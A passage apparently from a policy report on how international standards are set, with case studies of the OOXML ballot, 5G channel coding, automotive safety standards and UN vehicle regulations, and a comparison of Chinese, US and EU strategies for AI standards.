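Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format behind Microsoft Word's .docx documents. ISO and IEC had already published a standard for office documents in 2006, the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which IBM, Sun Microsystems and many open-source developers supported. Some governments wanted to store their records only in formats with an official standard, so recognition of OOXML as a standard could help Microsoft keep its public-sector contracts.

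Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry association, where a committee chaired by two Microsoft employees expanded it from about 2,000 pages to 6,000. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and sent it to JTC 1's fast track. National bodies had one month to check the text for conflicts with existing standards and then five months to vote.

The draft failed both approval tests in its first ballot. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007), which reproduces ISO's announcement, reports that 53% of the P-members voting were in favour and 26% of all votes were against. Seven months later, ISO (2008) announced that the draft had passed.

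| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| P-members, yes–no | 17–15 | 24–8 |
| P-members in favour (at least two-thirds needed) | 53% | 75% |
| All countries, yes–no | 51–18 | 61–10 |
| All votes against (no more than one-quarter allowed) | 26% | 14% |
| Result | failed | passed |

Microsoft's *Open XML Overwhelmingly Approved as an ISO / IEC standard (IS 29500)* gives the yes and no counts for 2008, which match ISO's percentages. In 2007 the draft missed the one-quarter limit on votes against by a single vote. If one opponent had abstained, 17 of 68 votes would have been against, exactly 25%. The P-members were the bigger obstacle, because five of the fifteen who opposed the draft had to switch to yes for it to reach two-thirds.

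JTC 1 had 41 P-members at the time of the first ballot. Two days after it closed, Michiel Leenaars of the Dutch chapter of the Internet Society estimated that 14 of the "original 30" members had voted against, in an email preserved in *ooXML* (Leenaars, 2007). If the estimate is right, only one of the eleven newcomers voted no, and the other ten voted yes or abstained. Many countries had a good reason to join, since the format was used in nearly every office. But such a lopsided split among newcomers is what one would expect if the draft's supporters had encouraged them to join.

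The draft failed in 2007 even with the newcomers. Whether they changed the result in 2008 depends on how each of them voted. If all eleven voted yes, the other members split 13 to 8, and their 62% support would not have been enough to pass the draft. If nine voted yes and two voted no, the others split 15 to 6, or 71% in favour, and the draft would have passed without the newcomers.

The best evidence of a company trying to buy influence comes from Sweden. A Microsoft employee sent a memo to two of the company's business partners, asking them to join the Swedish committee and vote for OOXML in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft itself reported the memo to the Swedish Standards Institute, saying that the employee had acted alone and against company policy, and that it had retracted the memo as soon as it found out. About 80% of the Swedish committee voted in favour, but the institute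 annulled the result because one company had cast more than one vote, which broke its rules regardless of the memo's effect. Sweden did not vote in the September ballot. The institute later changed its rules to require members to take part in the work before voting.

Critics described similar methods elsewhere. The campaign group FFII accused Microsoft of "committee stuffing in several countries" and of getting government ministers to intervene, in a press release passed on by the Finnish digital-rights group Effi. A critical blog reported that Microsoft's representatives in Portugal had tried to keep Sun out of a meeting by saying there were not enough chairs. These accounts come from opponents of the format. IBM and Sun sold competing products, so they also had commercial reasons to lobby.

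The executive board of INCITS, an information technology standards committee, decided the American vote. NIST, the US standards agency, held a seat on that board and believed the government should remain neutral unless a serious technical problem could not be resolved. The United States voted yes with comments. The largest American companies disagreed with one another, but their country had only one vote, so an argument inside the national committee determined the US position in Geneva.

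National bodies had submitted 3,500 comments with their first votes. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000, and Ecma answered them in a document of about 1,600 pages, which the national bodies had six weeks to study. They then met in Geneva for five days in February 2008. At eight hours a day, they would have had little more than two minutes for each issue. They discussed about a fifth of the proposed changes and voted on the rest without discussion, a method the meeting itself had approved.

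Countries then had 30 days to change their votes. ISO says the result changed because the revisions satisfied enough of the objectors, which may be true for some of them. The discussion covered issues many countries had called priorities, such as accessibility and date formats. FFII cited the same vote changes as proof of lobbying. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because the amendments and the lobbying came in the same months. A researcher would have to check whether each national body that switched had received the changes it asked for.

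The timing makes it hard to believe that every country had examined the improved text. The editor had a month to work the agreed changes into a document of some 6,000 pages, while the voting period was already running. The standards bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. One question was whether members had seen the final revisions before voting, according to Mackie (2008), in *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals*. To proceed, an appeal needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the technical boards of ISO and IEC, and none of the four got it, according to ISO's statement in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). The appeals could therefore fail even if fewer than two-thirds of the board members found the process fair. In September six national members, including South Africa, questioned ISO's relevance, according to the Mail & Guardian's *SA joins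 ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

ISO and IEC published the standard in November 2008. Ecma had wanted to maintain it, but a JTC 1 subcommittee took over the work and gave it to a working group with a Japanese convenor. Microsoft could still send people to the group, and five of the 16 people at one of its 2009 meetings were Microsoft employees. ODF also remained a standard, so governments could choose either format and still say they were following an ISO standard.

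### Channel coding for 5G, 2016

Radio signals pick up errors in transit, so a phone network adds extra bits to each message, calculated from the message itself, that let the receiver find and correct the errors. This method is called a channel code. A better code lets a network send more data with the same signal, and a company that holds patents on it can collect royalties on every phone that uses it.

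3GPP had three main candidates for 5G's error-correcting codes. 3G and 4G already used turbo codes, and some companies wanted to keep them. Robert Gallager had invented low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes at MIT around 1960, so the basic idea was long out of patent, though companies could still patent particular designs. Qualcomm was among the main supporters of LDPC codes. The Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan had published polar codes in 2009, and Huawei had invested heavily in making them practical.

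The working group for the radio link made the main decisions at two meetings in late 2016. In Lisbon in October, it chose LDPC codes for long blocks of mobile broadband data. In Reno in November, it extended them to short blocks and chose polar codes for control signals, the brief messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. There were sound technical reasons for the split, since LDPC decoders can work on many bits in parallel, which suits large amounts of data, and polar codes perform well on short messages. But the split also gave each of the two largest camps part of the standard, so we can't tell from the outcome how much of the decision was due to engineering and how much to bargaining.

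3GPP's members normally look for consensus. The chair asks who supports which proposal, and companies trade concessions until the objections stop. Formal votes on technical choices are rare, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass. Each member has one vote, but subsidiaries can also be members, so a corporate group may have several votes.

In JTC 1, Huawei and Lenovo would have to settle their differences in the Chinese mirror committee before China cast its single vote. In 3GPP, they could support different codes, and in Lisbon Lenovo supported LDPC codes for long data blocks, against Huawei's preference. By its own account, Lenovo then supported polar codes in Reno.

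Few people outside the industry noticed the 2016 vote in 3GPP until May 2018, when Chinese social media users accused Lenovo of betraying a Chinese technology. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, defended the company in an open letter, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for supporting polar codes. The dispute suggests that Chinese companies in 3GPP did not automatically vote as a bloc, at least in 2016. They may also have learned from it that the public expects them to vote together.

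5G patent figures give some idea of what companies gained. In *China's Evolution in International Standardization*, a background paper for a World Bank report, Gong and Zhang (2025) put the Chinese share of 5G patent families declared to the European institute ETSI at 40.8% in December 2024. A patent family is a set of patents in different countries on the same invention. They also calculated that, of the adopted proposals from the ten largest contributors, Chinese firms had submitted about 34%. Huawei contributed more proposals than any other company.

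Patent counts like these make influence look easier to measure than it is. Companies themselves declare that their patents may be essential to a standard, and ETSI does not check whether they are. The counts also treat central and minor inventions alike. The share of adopted proposals better reflects what happened in the meetings, but it covers only ten companies and gives a small correction the same weight as a new channel code.

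*An empirical study on the determinants of essential patent claims in compatibility standards* (Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari, 2011) examined which patents companies claimed as essential to W-CDMA, the main 3G technology. A patent's technical merit made such a claim more likely, but its owner's involvement in the standards work was a stronger predictor. Taking part therefore seems to benefit companies. The study does not prove that participants pushed inferior inventions into the standard, because people who attend meetings also learn early which inventions the text will need and can file patents to match.

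### Which lessons carry over to AI

According to Barrett, the worry that countries might capture standards bodies began with 5G in the 2010s and then spread to AI. He finds no clear sign so far that anyone has captured ISO or IEC, though he thinks the risk could still emerge. The older contests can help show how someone might try, but the potential gains are different for AI.

The OOXML contest is the most relevant to AI, because SC 42's drafts must pass the same two tests in a ballot of national bodies. A company with offices or business partners in twenty countries can still ask them to join twenty mirror committees. A P-member that joined last month also counts the same toward the thresholds as one that has worked on the subject for years. Sweden's reform, which requires people to take part before they vote, addresses part of this problem, but each national body sets its own rules for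 its mirror committee. A long AI document with a short deadline would be just as hard to examine as OOXML was, so the new adoption process for documents from outside ISO and IEC deserves attention.

WAPI lost partly because voters were reluctant to approve a security method they could not inspect. Voters might react the same way to an AI test that relied on one company's secret questions. Keeping the questions secret can be reasonable, since developers could otherwise train a model on them, but a committee would probably want an independent body to hold them.

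Compatibility matters much less for most AI standards so far than it did for Wi-Fi. A laptop that supports only WAPI cannot join a Wi-Fi network, whereas two companies with different procedures for managing AI risk can still trade with each other. In the coordination game, both countries got 0 if they failed to agree. With most AI standards so far, they would get less than if they agreed, but well above 0. A country that loses the vote therefore has less reason to follow the winner, and a large installed base has less effect on the result. Countries may end up with several AI standards side by side, as they did with document formats.

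Trade pressure might also work less well for AI. In the Wi-Fi dispute, the United States could point to a ban on imported laptops and threaten a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). If China or the EU required foreign providers of an online AI service to follow a domestic standard, it would be less clear whether the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applied.

Patents matter least, because most AI standards so far describe processes. We would therefore learn little about who shaped ISO/IEC 42001 by counting declared patents. Patents could matter more if committees standardise watermarks for AI-generated images or the protocols that AI agents use to exchange messages, because those standards would need compatible technology, which companies could own patents on.

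The 5G settlement would be difficult to repeat in a process standard. 3GPP could assign one code to the data channel and another to the control channel, and engineers could measure how well each performed. Two countries that disagree about how much bias a hiring system may show cannot divide the question that way. They can agree on a number between their positions or replace the number with the word "appropriate". If they choose the second option, the ballot may pass almost unanimously without showing that they disagreed.

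## What do car standards show about who sets the level of safety?

Carmakers had to settle on a level of safety long before AI developers did. Electronics can always fail, so someone has to decide how rare a fatal failure must be. ISO's car standards aim at the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is as vague as the AI Act's "appropriate". ISO's committees made the phrase more concrete with a rating method that each company applies to its own cars. Governments add regulations, which they vote on in a separate United Nations forum.

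### ISO 26262 and its German origins

ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in a car's electronics and software, such as an airbag that inflates for no reason. It derives from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems with roots in the process industry. In *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*, Ross (2016) recalls that German carmakers took notice when IEC 61508 became a German standard in 2001. Letters between their association, the VDA, and the country's technical inspection companies led to a working group of carmakers and suppliers, which Ross joined in 2004. That year the group designed the first structures of what became ISO 26262 and approached other countries. It worked out specific parameters, particularly with France.

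ISO's working group first met in Berlin in autumn 2005. Germany and France sent the largest delegations. Germany also had the advantage of supplying the first draft, which people still called the "FAKRA-Norm" after the German committee it came from. ISO published the standard in November 2011, with about 1,000 requirements in ten parts, and revised it in 2018.

Carmakers adopted ISO 26262 quickly even though no government ordered them to, according to Automotive IQ's *Car safety*. One reason is liability. A legal analysis published by the conference organiser IQPC explains that German law requires products to be safe without specifying how, so standards serve as a benchmark in contract and liability cases. A company whose car brakes for no reason would struggle to explain in court why it had ignored the standard its competitors followed. In Japan, more than 20 companies joined a research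 programme to help interpret the standard, according to the Japan Automobile Research Institute (JARI), which adds that the companies could make good use of their existing quality methods.

### From a hazard to a level

An engineer who applies ISO 26262 gives each hazardous event three ratings, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes as follows:

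- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether an average driver could still avoid the harm.

The sum of the three digits gives the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 means level D, which is the most demanding; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is below 7 or any digit is zero, the event gets no level, and ordinary quality management is enough.

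Suppose a driver-assistance system brakes hard for no reason on a motorway. The car behind may crash into the braking car at high speed, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is routine, so the exposure is E4. The level then depends on controllability.

| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid harm | Sum | Level | Target for hardware failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | fewer than 90% | 10 | D | under 1 in 100 million hours |
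| C2 | 90% to 99% | 9 | C | under 1 in 10 million hours |
| C1 | at least 99% | 8 | B | under 1 in 10 million hours (recommended) |
| C0 | practically all | – | none | none |

The last column gives the limit on random hardware failures that would cause the unwanted braking. For a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year, moving from C3 to C2 would raise that limit from four failures a year to forty. A company may instead base its target on experience with a similar, trusted design. There is no such figure for software.

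A lower level also saves money. *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) rated some hazards of a cruise control at level C, mostly because cars spend so much time on highways and city roads. It links high ratings to more expensive tests, greater complexity and longer development, and advises engineers to avoid unnecessarily high ones.

A company can get from C3 to C2 in two ways. It can fit a brake actuator that is only strong enough to slow the car gently, which makes the car safer by giving the drivers behind time to react. A software check that cuts the braking short would not count, because the rating has to ignore the system's own safety mechanisms. Or the company can leave the car as it is and take a more optimistic view of what drivers can do, which only makes the car cheaper to develop.

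An outsider would find it hard to prove that a company's rating of drivers' ability to avoid a crash is too optimistic. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can cope, a company would need 29 randomly chosen drivers to all avoid the crash. To show it for 99% of drivers, it would need 299. In practice, the rating may rest on the judgement of experienced testers, supported by statistics, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). The same paper finds that ISO 26262 lacks a truly objective rating method and compensates by asking experts to rate conservatively. To rate exposure, engineers can look up typical driving situations in a catalogue published by the VDA, so the German carmakers' association also supplies part of the basis for the ratings.

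Automation raises ratings because a person who isn't driving can't correct a fault. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking at level C and others at level D, and predicts that some systems will move to higher levels as drivers become less available to help. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that companies record the evidence behind each controllability rating, including tests that deliberately introduce faults and studies with observers. A reviewer could then trace how a company arrived at a rating such as C2, which would make the standard stricter even if no car's level changed.

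### When nothing is broken

A car can also brake needlessly when every part works as designed, for example because its camera mistakes a bridge's shadow for an obstacle. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. It lists as causes a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness when conditions vary, and unexpected decisions by algorithms. It describes these as especially relevant to machine learning.

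ISO first issued the text as a preliminary specification in 2019, and the full standard of 2022 extended it to all levels of driving automation. WG 8, the functional safety group that also maintains ISO 26262, drafted the text. The group began a revision in October 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*.

ISO 21448 sets no maximum accident rate. The developer sets its own criteria for accepting the remaining risk, looks for conditions that could trigger a hazard, and evaluates known and unknown scenarios. *Risk Management Core* (2023) observes that the standard mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for judging how serious a risk is. The company's ratings therefore matter under ISO 21448 too.

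In December 2024 ISO added ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, needs less agreement than a full International Standard. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2024) names WG 14 as the group responsible, which belongs to the same subcommittee for vehicle electronics as WG 8. Japan's national body, JISC, held the subcommittee's secretariat, according to the cover of the ISO draft. The car industry kept the safety of its AI in its own committee rather than having SC 42 write the specification, although ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) relates its concepts to SC 42's vocabulary standard.

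Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer builds an "assurance argument", a documented case that the AI system poses no unreasonable risk. The specification covers choosing and maintaining training data, testing, and what to do when the developer retrains a model after release. It also discusses how to design thresholds and combine numerical targets with other arguments, but it does not specify how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The hardware failure rate in ISO 26262 comes closest to a common limit in any of these three documents.

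### Where governments vote

Binding vehicle rules come from a different body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29). It is part of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, though China, Japan and the United States also take part. Governments vote there, while industry associations attend and speak.

WP.29 runs two agreements because countries check cars differently. Under the 1958 agreement, a government authority approves each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own cars against federal standards, and the safety regulator can test the cars afterwards and order a recall. The United States, China and Canada therefore work under a parallel 1998 agreement, which produces global technical regulations that each country must put through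 its own law-making process. New regulations require a qualified majority under the 1958 agreement and consensus under the 1998 agreement, according to the Council of the EU.

### Regulation 157 and the speed limit

Regulation 157 shows what a home industry can gain from this system. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways at Level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Germany provided the secretary of the group that drafted it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), a page from a website that reproduces WP.29's session reports. *UN Regulations 2021* (2020), a reposted trade-press report, names Japan as Germany's co-leader. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation on uniform provisions* (2020), the regulation passed in June 2020 with 42 votes in favour, none against and one abstention. It came into force in January 2021 and allowed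 speeds of up to 60 km/h.

Unlike the ISO standards, the text that UNECE published contains a performance limit that a test track can check. If another car cuts in at a lower speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where *v* is the difference in speed. The first term is the warning a car needs if it brakes at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for the system's reaction. If the other car is 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) slower, the limit is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 8.7 metres. A system that hits the other car from ten metres away fails.

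In September 2020, before the regulation was in force, Germany proposed raising the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists eleven delegations as rather supportive, including China, France, Italy, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission. Switzerland opposed the increase because it was revising its traffic rules around the 60 km/h limit. Japan, Germany's co-leader, did not support the proposal either, nor did Canada or the United States.

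The proposal then took almost two years. A special group worked out requirements for following distances, wrong-way drivers and pedestrians on the motorway, and for slowing down when something impairs the sensors or brakes. A French expert pointed out that owners replace tyres, so the car might brake less well than it did in the test. WP.29 adopted the change in June 2022, and it took effect in January 2023. The motorcyclists' federation FEMA, in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022), insisted that motorcycle safety come first when automated cars change lanes at high speed.

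Germany's carmakers gained less than they might have hoped. Mercedes had introduced a Level 3 system in 2022, and BMW followed in March 2024 with a 6,000-euro option for traffic of up to 60 km/h. By February 2026 both had decided to leave the systems out of their revised models. BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Countries have to write the higher limit into national law before drivers can use it, and S&P Global (2026) found that only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had done so. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 system is driving, so it has reason to be cautious whatever the regulation allows.

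### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29 adopted rules for fully self-driving cars in two texts, one under each agreement, with the same technical requirements. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The other text, UN Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement that they had six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

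Governments chose to require a safety case for driverless cars, which is a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough for the market. They could have set a number instead, such as a maximum rate of injuries per million kilometres. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the rules rely more on the safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety and monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to show that it does. Under type approval, an authority then judges the evidence before the car goes on sale, and two authorities could judge the same evidence differently.

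Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States led this work jointly, each providing a co-chair. The group's four secretaries came from the American carmakers' council, the international carmakers' association, a Japanese vehicle standards centre and the engineers' association SAE International. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with leading the drafting of the core contents and submitting dozens of proposals. The American delegate in Geneva thanked the American carmakers' council for its leadership.

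Outsiders could propose changes too. An expert from the group Sentient Futures wanted the definition of "other road user" to include animals. Some other experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting put the question off until July.

The common UN text also leaves countries free to go further. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and for Level 4, where the car needs no human to take over. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework and said they did not definitively validate the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

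WP.29 avoided choosing between type approval and self-certification by adopting two parallel texts. IEC had avoided a similar choice over fast-charging plugs for electric cars. Japanese companies backed CHAdeMO, German and American carmakers backed CCS, and China had its own design, GB/T. IEC's 2014 standard for these connectors, IEC 62196-3, included all of them, with separate North American and European versions of CCS. Each group could then call its plug an international standard, but a car still could not charge at a station without a compatible plug. The EU made the choice for Europe with a directive that year requiring new public fast chargers to offer the European CCS plug.

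### Did the leaders lower the level?

There is little sign that German leadership made ISO 26262 lax. A committee of the US National Academies visited four large carmakers and a supplier for *Safety Assurance Processes for Automotive Electronics*, and found that manufacturers already followed many similar safety processes. The standard seems to have made much of this good practice a common requirement, which would have brought weaker companies closer to the leaders' level of safety. German companies had several years' head start, so the standard may also have raised their rivals' costs. But if Japanese companies could keep using their existing methods, as JARI suggests, the extra cost was probably modest.

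The method is a weaker guide to how safe a given car is, because the company rates its own hazards. A direct test would be to give the same braking system to engineers from several companies and compare the levels they assign. If the companies that would spend the most to meet level D repeatedly assigned C, the method would be too easy to manipulate, whoever wrote it.

Leadership in WP.29 gave Germany a way to put its proposals forward, and its industry eventually got the higher speed, but the other governments took their time and attached conditions. Regulation 157 is the best evidence here that a political body can agree on a strict number. Agreement was possible because the task was narrow: one type of road, a low maximum speed and a few dangerous manoeuvres that engineers could describe in a formula. For cars that drive themselves everywhere, the same governments went back to relying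 on arguments and evidence. The carmakers' associations welcomed this flexibility, but their influence may not explain it, since nobody has a formula for every situation on a city street.

General-purpose AI is more like driving on city streets than on motorways, so standards committees will probably also let each company assess for itself what level of safety is enough, as ISO/IEC 42001 already does. Carmakers make such assessments knowing that an approval authority may reject the car, a regulator may recall it or a court may ask how they arrived at a C2 rating, but most AI developers face no approval authority.

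## What strategies do China, the United States and the European Union follow?

China, the EU and the United States all want to lead on AI standards, and their strategies differ mainly in whom they rely on. China's ministries work closely with its companies, while the United States leaves most of the work to companies. The EU relies on national standards bodies, and the European Commission can step in if they fail. Governments have taken more of the initiative on AI than they did on the car safety standard ISO 26262, which German carmakers started work on through their own trade association.

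### China

China's central document on standards is the National Standardisation Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in October 2021. It grew out of a research project called China Standards 2035, and many Western commentators still call the policy by that name.

The outline set goals for 2025. More than half of research projects on key technologies should produce standards, and drafting a national standard should take no more than 18 months on average. China should also turn more than 85% of international standards into national ones. The market should supply standards alongside the government, which until then had dominated. The outline lists AI among a few fields for standards research, along with quantum information and biotechnology.

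SAC, China's national standards body, is part of the country's market regulator. The industry ministry has more say over AI companies, and one of its institutes, CESI, runs the Chinese mirror committee for SC 42. Companies such as Huawei and Baidu supply many of the experts. This gives China much of what Mattli and Büthe thought made Europe influential: companies hear early about new projects, and the country presents a single position.

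In 2024 China's industry ministry and three other agencies set AI targets to meet by 2026. China was to have more than 50 new national and industry standards, have more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying them, and take part in writing at least 20 international standards. The last target is easy to meet, because a country counts as taking part as soon as it has an expert in the working group.

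Some Chinese local governments also pay companies for standards work. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies, has described rewards of up to a million yuan (about 150,000 dollars) for leading an international standard. The effect probably depends on when the government pays. A company paid once a committee registers its project can profit from proposing standards nobody needs, whereas one paid only on publication has to write a text that other countries will accept.

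The Chinese government can make a standard compulsory at home. Since September 2025, providers in China have had to follow a national standard on labelling AI-generated content.

China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. In the plan, the Chinese government supports dialogue among national standards bodies and wants ISO, IEC and the UN's telecoms agency, ITU, to play a large part. It calls for faster work on standards for safety, industry and ethics, and for standards that help eliminate algorithmic bias. The government also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organisation and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. ITU suits a government-led approach better than ISO does because governments hold the formal vote at ITU.

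Chinese officials describe their strategy partly as catching up. China rejoined ISO only in 1978 and then spent decades mostly adopting standards that others had written. Chinese writers on standards often mention the early 2000s, when the country's DVD player makers had to pay foreign patent holders a large share of what they earned on each player. According to a popular Chinese business saying, third-rate companies make products, second-rate companies make technology and first-rate companies make standards.

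Chinese officials also say China is providing public goods. In the 2021 outline, they promise to meet the country's obligations as a member of international standards bodies, help write standards on climate change and clean water, and support developing countries that want to use standards. Xi Jinping called standards a "common language" of the world in a letter to ISO's 2016 assembly in Beijing.

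Western governments more often see China's standards work as a bid for strategic control. In its 2023 standards strategy, the Biden administration wrote that strategic competitors were trying to skew international standards in their favor to serve military-industrial and autocratic aims. The European Commission complained more mildly in 2022 that other countries had become more assertive. Western governments worry partly about the independence of Chinese experts, who may not feel free to accept a better foreign proposal if the state chooses the projects, rewards the companies and runs the national body that votes.

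Some of the evidence fits both accounts. China aims to adopt 85% of international standards, which it would hardly do if it only wanted to replace foreign standards with its own. But the more international standards it adopts, the more it gains from influencing their content. Paying companies to lead projects looks more like industrial policy than a public good. On the other hand, Huawei and Lenovo supported different codes for 5G in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with tight central control, at least at that time. It would help to know how Chinese experts respond to a foreign proposal that is clearly better than theirs, and how much work they put into standards that don't benefit Chinese companies.

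### The United States

The United States relies on a private association, ANSI, rather than a state body like SAC. INCITS runs the American mirror committee for SC 42. Companies pay to belong and supply most of the experts. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use standards from private bodies where practical instead of writing their own, and NIST coordinates what the agencies do. American officials have long argued that this system produces better standards, because the people who write them know the technology and have to sell products that use it.

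The Biden administration kept this model in its May 2023 strategy for critical and emerging technologies, promising more research to support standards, wider participation, training for new experts, and efforts to keep the international process fair. NIST later offered up to 15 million dollars over five years for a centre to support this work, and chose ASTM International, a private standards body, to run it.

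The US government had also unintentionally made it harder for American companies to participate. In May 2019 it put Huawei on an export blacklist, and some American companies then limited their participation in working groups that Huawei attended, because their lawyers could not rule out that discussing a draft counted as exporting technology. The Commerce Department exempted standards work in June 2020 and widened the exemption in 2022.

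The Trump administration has continued to rely on industry but has been much more openly competitive. In June 2025 it renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the task of helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July, lists more than 90 federal actions, several of them on standards, according to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025).

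In a passage of the plan headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complains that many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce departments to use the country's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to argue for approaches that promote innovation and reflect American values. It names the UN, the OECD and ITU, among others, but not ISO or IEC, where ANSI and American companies already have a strong position.

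NIST has begun to write first drafts of standards itself. In a pilot project announced in March 2025, its staff collect suggestions, write a "zero draft", publish it for comment and then offer it to a private standards body, whose members can change it freely. The first topics include how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. NIST's stated reason is speed, but supplying the first draft also gives it influence. American companies have long contradicted one another at international meetings, and the project could reduce this by letting them settle some of their differences beforehand.

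In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as booking travel or changing code. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols developed by the community, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST says the market may fragment and adoption may suffer without confidence that agents are reliable and can work with one another. It also wants the benefits to reach people across the world. Elsewhere, though, NIST describes the purpose as "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The Directives forbid taking a national position in a working group, so an American convenor could hardly repeat that phrase there.

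The work on open-source protocols may matter most. American companies have already given two widely used protocols for agents, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. If most developers adopt these, ISO and IEC may receive agent protocols the way they received Wi-Fi, as finished texts that engineers elsewhere continue to maintain.

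Funding is a weak point in the US strategy. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget by 325 million dollars, even though the strategy gives the agency more to do. Congress sets the final budget. Writing drafts and sending people to years of meetings takes experienced staff, and companies would pay for only some of that work.

### The European Union

The EU's approach starts from its product laws, which depend on standards for their detail. The European Commission's February 2022 strategy aimed to identify needs for standards earlier, improve governance, support innovation, train new experts and strengthen European leadership in global standards (European Commission, 2023). The Commission also planned a high-level forum to advise on priorities and a Chief Standardisation Officer to guide work across its departments, according to Digital Watch's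 *European Commission launches standardisation strategy*.

The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation also allows it to fund the European standards bodies, and the StandICT.eu programme gives grants to European experts who work on international standards for information technology. The European Commission's annual work programme, such as the *Programa de trabajo de la Unión de 2026 sobre normalización europea* (2026), lists the standards it plans to request.

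The 2022 strategy came with Regulation 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. It amended Article 10 of the European Union's *European standardisation* (2012), the regulation that governs requested standards. Only national standards bodies from the EU and the European Economic Area may now decide whether to accept a request, start the projects it requires, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

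This changed little in CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national bodies, apart from the separate count of votes. The main target was ETSI, where companies from anywhere can join through a European office and cast their own votes. *Feedback on the revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012 & the Standardisation Strategy*, from Eurosmart, an association of digital security companies, welcomed the change for putting national bodies "in the driving seat". But the law covers only decisions, so American and Chinese companies can still send experts to help draft standards. They can also join mirror committees, for example through a German subsidiary.

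In May 2023, the Commission formally requested standards for the AI Act from only CEN and CENELEC. The news site Euractiv had reported that the Commission left ETSI out because it feared the influence of non-European companies there. That motive would be consistent with the 2022 law, but the fact that JTC 21 was already working on AI could also explain the choice. Leaving ETSI out had a drawback, because it has long experience with cybersecurity, one of the subjects of the request.

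### When the Commission writes the text itself

If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can adopt common specifications. These are technical rules in the form of an implementing act, a type of EU law that applies an existing one. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

Article 41 of the AI Act limits when the Commission may do this. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have happened:

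- the standards bodies refused the request
- they missed the deadline
- their text does not deal adequately with fundamental rights
- their text does not comply with the request.

Another condition is that the Official Journal lists no suitable standard and the Commission does not expect to list one within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes the standards bodies. If the Commission later lists a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the specification.

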